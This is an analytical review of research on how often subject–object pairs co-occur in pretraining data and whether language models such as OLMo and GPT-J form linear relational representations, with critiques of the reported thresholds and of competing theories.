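Document counts are a good enough substitute for sequence counts when ranking relations by frequency, but they are less suitable for comparing thresholds between models. GPT-J's threshold is 1,097 in document counts, which the conversion derived from Dolma would turn into about 720 in sequence counts. That would widen the gap between GPT-J and OLMo-7B, whose threshold is 1,998 in sequence counts. But the conversion may not hold for GPT-J's training data, the Pile, which has a different mix of documents, including whole books.

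GPT-J's training run also went through English Wikipedia more than once. If an index holds only one copy of each article, its count will be too low for facts that appear mostly in Wikipedia. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by long documents, and nobody has measured either for GPT-J.

### Averaging over a relation

The threshold applies to a single average over all of a relation's subject–object pairs, so the choice of average can determine whether the relation passes. Suppose a relation has ten pairs, and one co-occurs 20,000 times while the other nine co-occur 10 times each. The arithmetic mean is 20,090 divided by 10, or 2,009. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is about 21. The relation is just above OLMo-7B's threshold by the arithmetic mean and far below it by the geometric mean.

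Merullo and colleagues plot the "average" co-occurrence frequency on a logarithmic axis. This would ordinarily mean the arithmetic mean, with the logarithm applied afterwards, but it could also mean an average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a geometric mean. One reason to expect the arithmetic mean is that a geometric mean is zero whenever a single pair has a count of zero. That must happen often at the first checkpoint, when even a pair with 20 co-occurrences in the full corpus probably has none yet. Merullo and colleagues could have avoided the problem by adding one to every count or dropping the pairs with zero counts. Anyone who applies the thresholds to another corpus needs to know which average they used, and their released code should show it.

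If a relation's average is an arithmetic mean, a few very common pairs can raise it without giving the model much more evidence about the rest, so we can infer little about individual pairs from the threshold. In the example, nine of the ten pairs co-occur far fewer than 2,000 times, but a causality score above 0.9 would still require edits to work for nearly all the pairs.

The arithmetic mean also depends on which pairs a dataset includes. Adding ninety more pairs with 10 co-occurrences each to the example lowers the mean from 2,009 to about 210, although the training text is the same. The geometric mean only drops from 21 to 11. The Relations dataset covers far fewer countries than stars. A longer list of countries would probably include less prominent ones and lower that relation's average, while limiting the stars to the two dozen most famous would raise theirs. Some of the difference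 in frequency between two relations may therefore come from how many obscure examples the dataset includes for each.

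## The co-occurrence thresholds found in OLMo and GPT-J

For each OLMo model, Merullo and colleagues compared the causality scores and average co-occurrence counts of 24 factual relations at eight checkpoints, which gives 192 data points. GPT-J has only 24 data points, all from the end of its training. The table shows each model's threshold, the average co-occurrence count above which the mean causality score exceeds 0.9.

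| Model | Parameters | Points measured | Co-occurrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | End of training | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | Eight checkpoints | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | Eight checkpoints | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract gives the two lower thresholds in the opposite order. There, the maps form "in OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6B)" at 1,000 and 2,000 co-occurrences "respectively", which would give OLMo-7B the lowest threshold. The exact values next to the plots are more likely to be right, and anyone who quotes only the abstract will swap the two models.

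The thresholds are less precise than they look. To three decimal places, the natural logarithms of 1,097, 1,998 and 4,447 are 7.000, 7.600 and 8.400. This is almost certainly not chance, so Merullo and colleagues probably tried thresholds at regular steps on a logarithmic axis and converted the result back into a count. A step of 0.1 on that axis changes the count by about 10%, and a step of 0.2 by about 22%. The spacing of the relations adds more uncertainty. GPT-J's 24 relations span roughly ten logarithmic units, so neighbouring relations differ in frequency by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and the threshold could be placed anywhere between two of them. GPT-J's threshold is better described as somewhat over a thousand than as 1,097.

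### How closely linearity follows frequency

Across relations, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in causality that a linear fit accounts for, which is about 67% for the co-occurrence count, 44% for subject frequency and 35% for object frequency.

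It makes sense that the co-occurrence count correlates most strongly if a model needs text that connects the two terms. "English" is a very common word, but most texts that contain it don't connect it with Jamaica. The three counts also tend to rise together, since countries that people write about a lot appear more often with their capitals. So the lower correlations for single terms may partly reflect how often the terms co-occur, and the correlation for co-occurrence may partly reflect how often each term appears.

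With so few relations, it is uncertain how far the correlation of 0.82 exceeds the 0.66. If the 0.82 comes from 24 relations at one checkpoint, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.92, and the interval for 0.66 runs from about 0.35 to 0.84. Pooling all eight checkpoints would add little information, because the same 24 relations recur at each of them. The relations are also not fully independent, because four of them (capital, largest city, language and currency) describe the same countries, and a country that is prominent in the corpus raises the average for all four.

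The relations rank consistently across models. Merullo and colleagues highlight five relations in their plots and order them from best to worst at the final checkpoints: countries and their largest cities, countries and currencies, companies and headquarters, companies and chief executives, and stars and constellations. The causality scores that Hernandez and colleagues had measured in GPT-J give the same order.

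For the commonsense relations, where co-occurrence is a less reliable proxy for frequency, the correlation in OLMo-7B was only 0.42, so a straight line accounts for about 18% of the variation. The correlation could be weak because the counts are poorer or because frequency matters less for such relations, and we can't tell which from this result. It also comes from only eight relations, which Merullo and colleagues followed over the same eight checkpoints. For eight independent points, a correlation of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.87, which includes zero.

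### "Regardless of when"

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote on their conference poster, *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs' hidden representations*, that a relation that is common enough has linear structure at any pretraining step. They also conclude in the paper that the number of occurrences matters "regardless of when" they happen.

If the developers shuffled the text well, each relation appears at a roughly constant rate. A relation with 2,000 co-occurrences in two trillion tokens should then have had about 41 of them after 41 billion tokens. A relation that already has 1,998 by that point should reach about 97,000 by the end. The table uses the same calculation to give, for each checkpoint, the final average count a relation needs to have passed the threshold by then.

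| Tokens processed | Final count needed, OLMo-7B | Final count needed, OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 41 billion | 97,000 | 217,000 |
| 104 billion | 38,000 | 86,000 |
| 209 billion | 19,000 | 43,000 |
| 419 billion | 9,500 | 21,000 |
| 628 billion | 6,400 | 14,000 |
| 838 billion | 4,800 | 11,000 |
| 1 trillion | 3,800 | 8,500 |
| 2 trillion | 2,000 | 4,400 |

The relations above the threshold at the first checkpoint are therefore extremely common, and most are presumably about countries. Their causality scores were already high when OLMo-7B had completed about 2% of its training and was much worse at almost everything than it would be at the end.

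Merullo and colleagues report that relations above the threshold score highly at any stage of training, which counts against two simpler explanations. If a relation became linear by making up a large enough share of the text, the count at the boundary between linear and non-linear relations would have to grow about 49-fold between the first checkpoint and the last, because a relation that appears at a constant rate always has the same share. If linear maps were a product of long training, a relation with 2,000 co-occurrences at the last checkpoint should score much higher than another relation with 2,000 at the first.

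Relations with the same co-occurrence count at different checkpoints are different relations, so comparing them mixes the effect of training time with differences between kinds of fact, such as the number of possible answers. For example, the relation with 2,000 co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens may link countries to their currencies, while the one with 2,000 at the end of training may link bands to their lead singers. Following a single relation through training avoids this problem, but its count then rises together with everything else the model learns. In a shuffled corpus no relation is rare early and common late, so these data can't fully separate the effect of count from the effect of training time.

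Merullo and colleagues report one threshold per model, so readers could easily miss a modest drift during training, say from 3,000 co-occurrences early on to 1,500 at the end. Separate thresholds for early and late checkpoints would have helped.

Merullo and colleagues became more careful about claiming causation. The abstract of a 2024 workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, concludes that linear representations appear to form "as a result of consistent repeated occurrences" and not because of lengthy pretraining. The ICLR version drops this sentence from the abstract and changes "reliably forms" to "consistently (but not exclusively) forms". The later wording fits the evidence better.

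Merullo and colleagues chart each relation's recall accuracy and causality score at every checkpoint, apparently sorted by overall performance. The relation between Pokémon and the forms they evolve into moved up a lot during training. In OLMo-7B, it ranked last of the 24 relations at the first two checkpoints and 11th by 419 billion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it stayed in the last two places until one trillion tokens and reached 18th only at the end. This is what you would expect if the relation passed a critical co-occurrence count during training, and did so much later in the smaller model. By contrast, the relation between stars and their constellations stayed among the last five at every checkpoint of both models. The ranking mixes accuracy with causality, so it is only indirect evidence about linearity.

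### What a relation above the threshold has in common with the others

The threshold describes an average over relations, so a single relation above it can still have a low causality score. Suppose five relations have average counts of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000, with causality scores of 0.70, 0.85, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. Their mean score is 0.902. If the mean covers every relation at or above the threshold, as the heading of the published table suggests, then the threshold is 1,000. The most common relations raise the mean enough to put the threshold there, even though the relations at 1,000 and 3,000 score only 0.70 and 0.85.

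The cut-off of 0.9 is also a choice. Any curve that rises above 0.9 crosses it somewhere, whether it jumps or climbs steadily. If causality rose by 0.1 each time the count grew by a factor of 2.7, a cut-off of 0.8 would lower OLMo-7B's threshold from 1,998 to about 735. Showing that causality jumps near 2,000 co-occurrences would require finding that a step-shaped curve fits better than a smooth one. A correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the count is at least as compatible with a gradual rise. This may not matter much in practice, because a gradual rise that levels off near 1 still gives a useful rule of thumb.

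The threshold is a poor guide to relations that fall below it, because some of them also have linear maps. You can be fairly confident that a relation averaging 50,000 co-occurrences has a linear map, but one averaging 200 may or may not have one.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might one day improve or control models by adjusting the training data to meet specific frequency thresholds. Suppose a developer wanted a linear map from medicines to their side effects, and added enough text to bring the average co-occurrence count to 2,000. This would work only if frequency itself produces the map. Common relations might instead be linear because of some other property, such as having a small set of familiar answers. The thresholds alone don't show which explanation is correct.

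### Model size

OLMo-1B needed about 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues list model size and frequency among the factors related to the formation of linear maps, and a larger model plausibly learns more from each example.

GPT-J is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B, but OLMo-7B's threshold is 1.8 times as high. That gap is almost as large as the one between OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, even though OLMo-7B is seven times the size of OLMo-1B, so something other than size clearly affects the threshold. The cause could be the difference in training data. The use of document counts for GPT-J probably doesn't explain the gap, since sequence counts would widen it. The two OLMo models also come from different releases, the 7B model from April 2024 and the 1B model from July 2024.

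Three models are too few to average out such differences. The comparison between the two OLMo models is better, because Merullo and colleagues measured and counted both in the same way, but it is a single comparison. The section on rival explanations covers a later study by Rohweder and colleagues, which retested the role of co-occurrence on OLMo 3.

### Linearity and recall

Frequent facts are also the ones that models get right, so a linear map might simply be a by-product of knowing the answers. Merullo and colleagues compared the causality score with five-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt begins with five worked examples. They found that the two were closely correlated across relations, but argue that accuracy and linear maps are "somewhat independent", and exceptions to the correlation support this.

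Stars and constellations are the clearest exception. OLMo-7B reached 84% accuracy on them with five examples, but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus, roughly a hundredth of the model's threshold. Products and the companies that make them, which also co-occur rarely, were the only other relation with accuracy far above its causality score. In these cases the model evidently finds the answer in a way that a single affine map doesn't capture well. It may store the facts one by one, or it may use clues in the names. The name "Alpha Centauri" closely resembles that of its constellation, Centaurus, so a model could connect the two even with little training text about the star.

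Foods and their countries of origin show the opposite pattern, with a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of 42%. These figures probably come from an early checkpoint, since the relation ranks near the top in the final OLMo-7B. Edits can succeed more often than the model answers correctly because an edit only has to move the model from its current answer to another food's country. That can work if the model has a regular way of getting from a food to a country, even if it links many foods to the wrong country. This fits the finding that maps fitted on wrong answers work about as well as maps fitted on correct ones.

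The link between accuracy and causality is much weaker for individual examples than for whole relations. As part of their work on predicting term frequency, Merullo and colleagues also correlated the scores with each other across individual examples. In OLMo-7B, accuracy had a correlation of −0.03 with the ordinary causality score and 0.18 with hard causality, the stricter version. In GPT-J the figures were −0.12 and 0.17. Accuracy correlated more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.40 in OLMo-7B and 0.34 in GPT-J. So a high causality score for a relation suggests that the model does well on it overall, but the edits are hardly more likely to work on facts the model gets right than on facts it gets wrong.

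A model can recall a fact from a relation far below 2,000 co-occurrences, and it can have a fairly good linear map for a relation in which most of its answers are wrong. The threshold for linear structure is therefore not a threshold for knowledge. Nearly all other research on frequency measures recall, so its results don't directly apply to this threshold.

### Inserting new facts into pretraining

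Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, came closer to an experiment on frequency by controlling the training data. They resumed pretraining OLMo from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training batches. GPT-4 had generated these subjects for the study, so OLMo could not have learned about them earlier.

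Some passages appeared only once, and others appeared ten times, once every 100 updates, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. After each update, Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the right words in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one paraphrased, and one that required combining several of the passage's statements.

Each time a fact appeared, the probability of the right words jumped immediately, then decayed until the fact appeared again. Facts that appeared often enough accumulated these gains. The gain per appearance was no larger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones, but it was larger in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. Both results resemble those on linear maps, where a relation seems to need about the same number of co-occurrences at any stage of training and the larger OLMo model needs fewer. This similarity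 makes it more plausible that frequency helps cause linear representations to form, though Chang and colleagues did not test for linear structure.

Their passages also appeared about as often as the facts in a relation near the threshold. One update of OLMo-7B covers about 4.2 million tokens, so a passage that appears every 100 updates appears once every 420 million tokens, or about 4,800 times in a run of two trillion. But the passages appeared only ten times at this rate, and the model then forgot much of what it had gained.

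The share of the gain that the model retained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates since the last appearance. In OLMo-7B, the slope was between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the checkpoint and the test. If the logarithm is to base ten, the model lost roughly a seventh to a quarter of the original gain for every tenfold increase in updates. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster, and after 2,000 updates both had reached similar levels.

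From this, Chang and colleagues inferred a "learnability threshold", which is easy to confuse with a co-occurrence threshold. It is the longest interval between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact. At longer intervals, the model loses everything it gained from one appearance before the next, and further training doesn't help. They estimated the threshold from extrapolated curves and expect it to differ between kinds of fact. It was much shorter when they trained with smaller batches, which made the model forget faster.

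If forgetting affects linear structure in the same way, the spacing of co-occurrences must matter as well as their total count. A pair with 2,000 co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens appears about once every five updates. A pair that takes two trillion tokens to reach 2,000 appears about once every 240 updates, which leaves much more time to forget. Merullo and colleagues found high causality scores for both kinds of relation. Either linear structure is less sensitive to spacing than recall is, or 240 updates is short enough for the gains from each co-occurrence to add up.

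The results for stars are harder to reconcile with the idea of a longest interval. On average, a star and its constellation co-occur 21 times in two trillion tokens, or about once every 23,000 updates, and most pairs probably co-occur less often. Yet OLMo-7B gets most stars' constellations right when given five examples. Clues in the names may explain this, or related facts may reinforce each other, which Chang and colleagues mention as one reason the interval should vary.

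### Frequency and recall in models trained on Wikipedia

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) present a model suite that allows much more accurate counting of co-occurrences. They trained twelve models of up to one billion parameters on English Wikipedia and annotated every mention of a person, place or thing in it. The annotations distinguish the city of Buffalo from the football team and include indirect mentions, such as "the team". Each training sequence comes from a single article, so unrelated documents can't create false co-occurrences.

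They then tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and compared several predictors of accuracy in the one-billion-parameter model. The best predictor was the number of sequences containing both the subject and the answer, ahead of the counts for either term alone and Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. Models trained on broader data showed the same trend. Merullo and colleagues also found that pair counts were better predictors than single-term counts for linear maps, but their counts were less clean.

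Merullo and colleagues counted by matching names, which is noisier than the method of Gottesman and colleagues, who used a language model to judge whether retrieved passages referred to the right entity. When many passages were retrieved per entity, the language model's annotations stayed above 97% precision, while a case-sensitive search for the standard name fell to 84% and a case-insensitive search that included nicknames fell to 27%. Counting only texts that contain both the subject and the object presumably removes many of these errors, since a text with both "Buffalo" and "New York" is unlikely to be about the animal.

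All twelve models trained on the same text, so Gottesman and colleagues could also isolate the effect of size. Larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer co-occurred in at least 100 sequences, but hardly better on rarer ones. Size therefore seems to help a model recall facts that are already fairly common. This roughly fits the lower threshold of OLMo-7B, although the twelve models are all small and the study did not measure linearity.

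Frequency only partly determined which facts the model learned and kept. Gottesman and colleagues compared checkpoints 20,000 updates apart and found that the one-billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences and learned 8% of those with one to ten. The timing also depended on the relation. The model learned most about religions between 60,000 and 80,000 updates, and most about countries between 80,000 and 100,000. A single threshold for all relations probably averages over differences like these.

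Frequent facts were also harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement before a prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model repeated it. This worked best when the subject and its true answer had rarely co-occurred. Edits to hidden states, which the causality score measures, work best for relations whose pairs co-occur often, so the same fact can be hard to override with a false statement but easy to edit in the hidden states. A false statement has to compete with what the model has learned about France, while a hidden-state edit replaces part of that information before the later layers use it.

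How the text refers to the entities may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of training steps in which the text referred to both entities by name rather than by a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The difference was slight for facts with between 10 and 1,000 co-occurrences, and there was none for the rarest facts. These results concern recall, so they are only weak evidence against Merullo and colleagues' speculation that how facts are presented hardly affects linear maps.

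## Why frequent co-occurrence could produce linear structure

Co-occurrence counts correlate with causality scores, but the correlation doesn't explain how thousands of texts about France and Paris would make a model's computation more linear. Several theories describe how linear structure can arise in models that learn to predict words, but they were not developed to explain the thresholds. A theory that explained them would predict that linear maps start to work above some count, predict that this count is around one to four thousand, or explain why OLMo-1B needs more than twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B.

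### Word vectors and analogies

The puzzle of linear structure predates transformers. Programs such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector, regardless of context, and researchers found that they could solve analogies by arithmetic on these vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, other than the three inputs, is "queen". This works if "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman". It is a special case of an affine map, in which the matrix is the identity and only the added vector b changes the input.

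Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, derived the conditions under which a whole set of pairs differs by one vector. They start from *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. Then they add the logarithm of the joint probability to get the *co-occurrence shifted PMI*, or csPMI:

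PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(y | x) × p(x | y)]

The last form follows from the definition of conditional probability and is easier to interpret. Here p(Paris | France) is the share of words near "France" that are "Paris". The csPMI of two words is high when each makes up a large share of the words near the other.

In their theory, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. If every country and its capital have the same csPMI, every country is therefore the same distance from its capital. The theorem also requires that France and Hungary have the same csPMI as Paris and Budapest, and that the four word vectors lie in one plane. The four vectors then form the corners of a parallelogram, so the vector from France to Paris has the same direction and length as the vector from Hungary to Budapest.

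Suppose "Paris" makes up 1% of the words near "France", and "France" makes up 2% of the words near "Paris". The product of these shares is 0.0002, and its natural logarithm, the csPMI, is −8.5. Suppose also that "Hungary", "Budapest" and their co-occurrences are all a tenth as common. The shares are then the same, so the csPMI is still −8.5. But if "Bern" makes up 0.1% of the words near "Switzerland", and "Switzerland" makes up 2% of the words near "Bern", that pair has a csPMI of −10.8. The arrow between "Switzerland" and "Bern" is therefore longer than the other two, and the analogy fails for Switzerland.

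So the theorem itself contains no minimum frequency. Hungary and Budapest meet the condition as well as France and Paris do, with a tenth of the co-occurrences. Frequency matters only because the theorem assumes vectors that reproduce the corpus statistics exactly, and trained vectors don't. Training penalises an error on a common pair more than one on a rare pair, so the vectors fit common pairs better. Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and confirmed that the errors are less spread out at higher frequencies. These are some of their results:

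| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74% |
| Common country and capital | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95% |
| Verb and past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 1.16 | 87% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 4.01 | 9% |

Across the study's fourteen relations, the share of analogies solved had a correlation of −0.70 with the variance of the csPMI. The same figures give a correlation of about 0.75 between the share solved and the logarithm of the median count, so frequency predicts success about as well as csPMI variance, the quantity in the theorem. The two are hard to separate because a small change in a rare pair's count changes its csPMI a lot. There is no obvious frequency threshold, since comparatives did better than cities and states despite having less than a twentieth as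 many co-occurrences.

The capitals' count of about 3,400 is similar to the thresholds for OLMo, but this is probably a coincidence, because word-vector programs count words that appear within a short window, while Merullo and colleagues counted terms anywhere in a training sequence. Countries and currencies had the worst result here but have one of the highest causality scores in GPT-J.

Direct co-occurrence may not be necessary for analogies in word vectors. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) lists, among the findings any theory of analogies has to explain, that analogies survive when researchers remove from the data the pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". A proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues suggests why. It shows that this analogy holds exactly when, for any word w, the ratio of w's probability near "king" to its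 probability near "queen" equals the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman". Deleting the direct pairs changes a few of these ratios and leaves those for the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. If facts in language models behave similarly, the co-occurrence count might partly stand in for how much text there is about the subject and the object separately.

The theory also can't cover many of the relations in the threshold study. If adding the same vector to "Mexico" and "Argentina" gave "Spanish" both times, the two countries would need identical vectors. An LRE avoids this because its matrix can shrink the differences between them. Merullo and colleagues' claim that frequency "controls" linear structure in word vectors relies on the argument about errors, not on the theorem. That argument predicts that common relations should be more linear, but it doesn't give a threshold count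 or take model size into account.

### What the training objective encourages

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies a simplified model of next-token prediction. In this model, a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal or male, underlies all text. A context determines some of these concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The next token corresponds to a value for every concept, so here it is "king" or "queen".

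The language model has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, and it turns their products into probabilities with the softmax function. When you compare two tokens after the same context d, the normalising term cancels:

log [p(king | d) / p(queen | d)] = f(d) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Jiang and colleagues' first result requires these *log-odds* to depend only on the concept itself. Suppose the odds of male to female are 3 to 2 after every context that leaves gender open, whatever else the context specifies. The log-odds are then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) both have an inner product of about 0.41 with every such f(d). The two differences must therefore have the same projection onto the space spanned by these context vectors, which makes gender a single direction in that space.

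Real text rarely meets this condition, because the odds of "he" to "she" differ between a sentence about an admiral and one about a midwife. Jiang and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. Merullo and colleagues describe it as a "strong frequency-based condition" on the odds between subjects and objects, which is a bit misleading because the odds are between two values of a concept and stay the same if you double every count in the corpus.

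The second result covers the cases where the condition fails. One context might settle only that the next word is male, and another only that it is female. The model must give "queen" a probability near zero relative to "king" after the first context, and the reverse after the second. So g(king) − g(queen) must have a large positive inner product with the first context vector and a large negative one with the second, and so must g(man) − g(woman). Each pair therefore gives the same two-way classification problem, and gradient descent is known to converge to one particular direction in such problems. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences for all pairs line up as training continues indefinitely. If the context vectors are trained too, they line up with the same direction, provided that all these vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length.

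In simulations, small models learned from data with randomly generated dependencies among three to seven concepts. The differences between token vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means exactly parallel. This barely changed when some contexts were left out, which suggests that linear structure doesn't require carefully balanced data, at least at this tiny scale. In LLaMA-2, a comparison of translated sentences with token pairs for 27 concepts showed that matching concepts lined up better than unmatched ones, though far less closely than in the simulations.

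The price of these results is a long list of simplifications:

- every concept has two values, while a country can have any of about 200 capitals
- each token matches exactly one combination of concepts
- contexts and tokens have their own vectors in a lookup table, with no layers in between
- the proof for gradient descent treats one part of the training problem in isolation

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the guarantees apply only to the last layer, whose states the model multiplies by its token vectors, while in most experiments the linear structure is clearest in the middle layers. An LRE starts from one of those middle layers.

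A bigger difficulty for explaining the thresholds is that the theory predicts linear structure for every concept, so it can't explain why the map works on capitals and fails on chief executives. Merullo and colleagues make this point. Because the alignment happens only in the limit, the theory also doesn't specify how many examples are enough, though you could read it as predicting that more examples help.

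### Linearity as a property of the predictions

Marconato and colleagues proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, whether the property holds does not depend on which of these models' weights training finds.

The model's probabilities depend only on products of context vectors and token vectors, so you can multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix M and adjust the token vectors to compensate without changing any prediction. If the old model had the affine relation f(after) = W f(before) + b, the new one also has an affine relation, with MWM⁻¹ in place of W and Mb in place of b.

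On this view, training frequency could affect linearity only through the predictions a model learns. That makes it less surprising that GPT-J and OLMo rank the relations in the same order, since both learned to predict roughly similar English. But real models never make exactly the same predictions. The result also applies only to the states from which a model predicts the next token, so two models with identical predictions could still arrange their middle layers quite differently. Because it doesn't include co-occurrence counts or model size, it can rule out some explanations of the thresholds but can't explain them by itself.

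### Facts in the weights or in the subject's vector

The other theories explain linearity in terms of geometry. Research on how models store facts is more directly relevant to why only some relations have a linear map.

In the first account, a model's weights work as an *associative memory*. Each subject has a more or less random vector, and the weights contain a separate entry for each combination of subject and relation that produces the right answer. The main result is that a one-layer transformer with fixed random vectors can store all the facts about N subjects and R relations if its number of weights grows roughly in proportion to N times R (Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti, 2025, as summarised by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*). With this kind of storage, a linear map fitted on eight stars would be useless for a ninth,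 because nothing in the ninth star's vector indicates its constellation.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose an alternative in which the subject's vector already contains its answers. The vector for France would have one block of numbers for its capital, another for its currency and so on. A small network would then select the block for the requested relation.

The selection is a simple computation. Suppose each answer has a code made of 1s and −1s. For each block, the network computes a penalty that is 0 if the block belongs to the requested relation and at least 2 otherwise. It subtracts the penalty from the code and, separately, from the code's negative, sets any negative numbers to zero, and then subtracts the second result from the first. For the code (1, −1), a penalty of 0 gives (1, 0) minus (0, 1), which is the original code. A penalty of 2 makes every number negative after the first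 subtraction, so the block's output is all zeros.

The subject vectors can be short. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a dimension of 6R log₂N + 1 is enough for N subjects and R relations, because N distinguishable codes need only about log N digits each. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 numbers per subject. In practice, 128 were enough when the subject vectors could change during training, while frozen random vectors needed 512. Both accounts require a similar total amount of storage, but they differ in whether it sits in the subject vectors or in the rest of the network.

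In experiments with made-up facts, gradient descent found the second kind of solution by itself. For each relation, a linear map could recover the answers from the subject vectors almost perfectly. The most convincing test was to freeze the trained network, invent new facts, and compute subject vectors that encode them. The network then answered many questions about the new facts without retraining, so it had evidently learned to select answers in general rather than memorising particular ones. In the version with frozen subject vectors, the linear map did no better than chance.

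On this account, the two kinds of relation could plausibly be stored differently, with capitals as part of each country's vector and constellations mostly as separate entries in the weights. But Ravfogel and colleagues' training data contained every fact about equally often, and they say their setting leaves out frequency effects. Their theory therefore predicts a threshold in the dimension of the vectors, not in the number of co-occurrences.

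Limited space in the hidden states might explain why Merullo and colleagues found that relations had to be more common in OLMo-1B before they became linear, but the evidence is mixed. A smaller model usually has shorter hidden states, which can hold fewer relations, and training might favor the most common ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short, the most common error was to give an answer for the right subject but the wrong relation, as you would expect if relations compete for space. However, competition should make a relation's share of the text matter more than its absolute count, and the results from OLMo's checkpoints suggest the opposite.

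Another of their experiments shows that linear structure can form after far fewer examples. They trained a small one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences, five for each fact, and went through the set 20 times, so each fact appeared 100 times, about a twentieth of OLMo-7B's threshold. The model recalled 99% of the facts, and a linear probe on the subject's initial vectors ranked the right answer first for 71% of the facts about subjects it had not been trained on. The figures aren't directly comparable with OLMo's, because the training text contained only these facts and a probe is an easier test than the causality score. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any theory that predicts a universal minimum of 1,000 or 2,000 co-occurrences.

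### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether ordinary language models encode answers linearly in the subject's hidden state. They used facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and five models ranging from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to Qwen3 with 14 billion. For each relation, they trained an affine probe on 80% of the subjects to predict the decoder's vector for the first token of the answer. They then checked whether, for the remaining subjects, the probe ranked the correct first token above all others in the vocabulary.

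At the best layer, and averaged over the five models, the probes found the right token for 63% of the facts about people, 52% of those about companies and 38% of those about films. Because Claude had compiled these facts, a second test on three models used facts from the T-REx dataset. There the probes were right in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for spoken languages but only 30% to 40% for places of birth.

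Model size made little difference. For people, the smallest model scored 58% and the two largest scored 66%. For companies, the smallest model scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1 8B. These scores don't measure how many co-occurrences a model needs, and the models were trained on different data, but the scores offer little support for the idea that larger models are generally much more linear.

Ravfogel and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hernandez and colleagues, who reported that subject states do not linearly encode the decoder's vectors for the answers. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to more data per relation and a better training objective. They also describe their target as more demanding than that of an LRE, which only has to predict the final hidden state.

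It is debatable whether the probe's task is more demanding than the LRE's. The decoder's vector for "France" is the same for every subject born there, so the probe in effect learns to sort subjects by answer, and it has hundreds of labelled examples. An LRE has eight examples and must reproduce a state that the model computed. The two methods may test different claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation contains information in linear form from the claim that the model uses it. For these pretrained models, the probes support only the first claim, while the causality score tests the second.

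If probes can find linear structure that LREs miss, the co-occurrence threshold might partly mark the frequency at which the eight-example method begins to work. The probe results don't establish this, because they provide little evidence about rare facts. The instructions for compiling the dataset asked for well-known entities, and the T-REx test kept only facts that each model already knew. To test this, someone would have to run both methods on the same relations, including rare ones such as stars and constellations, in a model with public training data.

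### Errors that shrink with frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues' argument about errors probably comes closest to predicting a threshold. They assume that the variance of the error falls towards zero as a pair becomes more common, but don't say how fast. The variance might fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the co-occurrence count, as it does for the average of n independent measurements. The typical error would then fall in proportion to 1/√n. For example, if the typical error is 4.5 after one co-occurrence and a linear map works once it falls to 0.1, the map needs (4.5 / 0.1)² = 2,025 co-occurrences.

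I chose those numbers to land near OLMo-7B's threshold, so they explain nothing by themselves.

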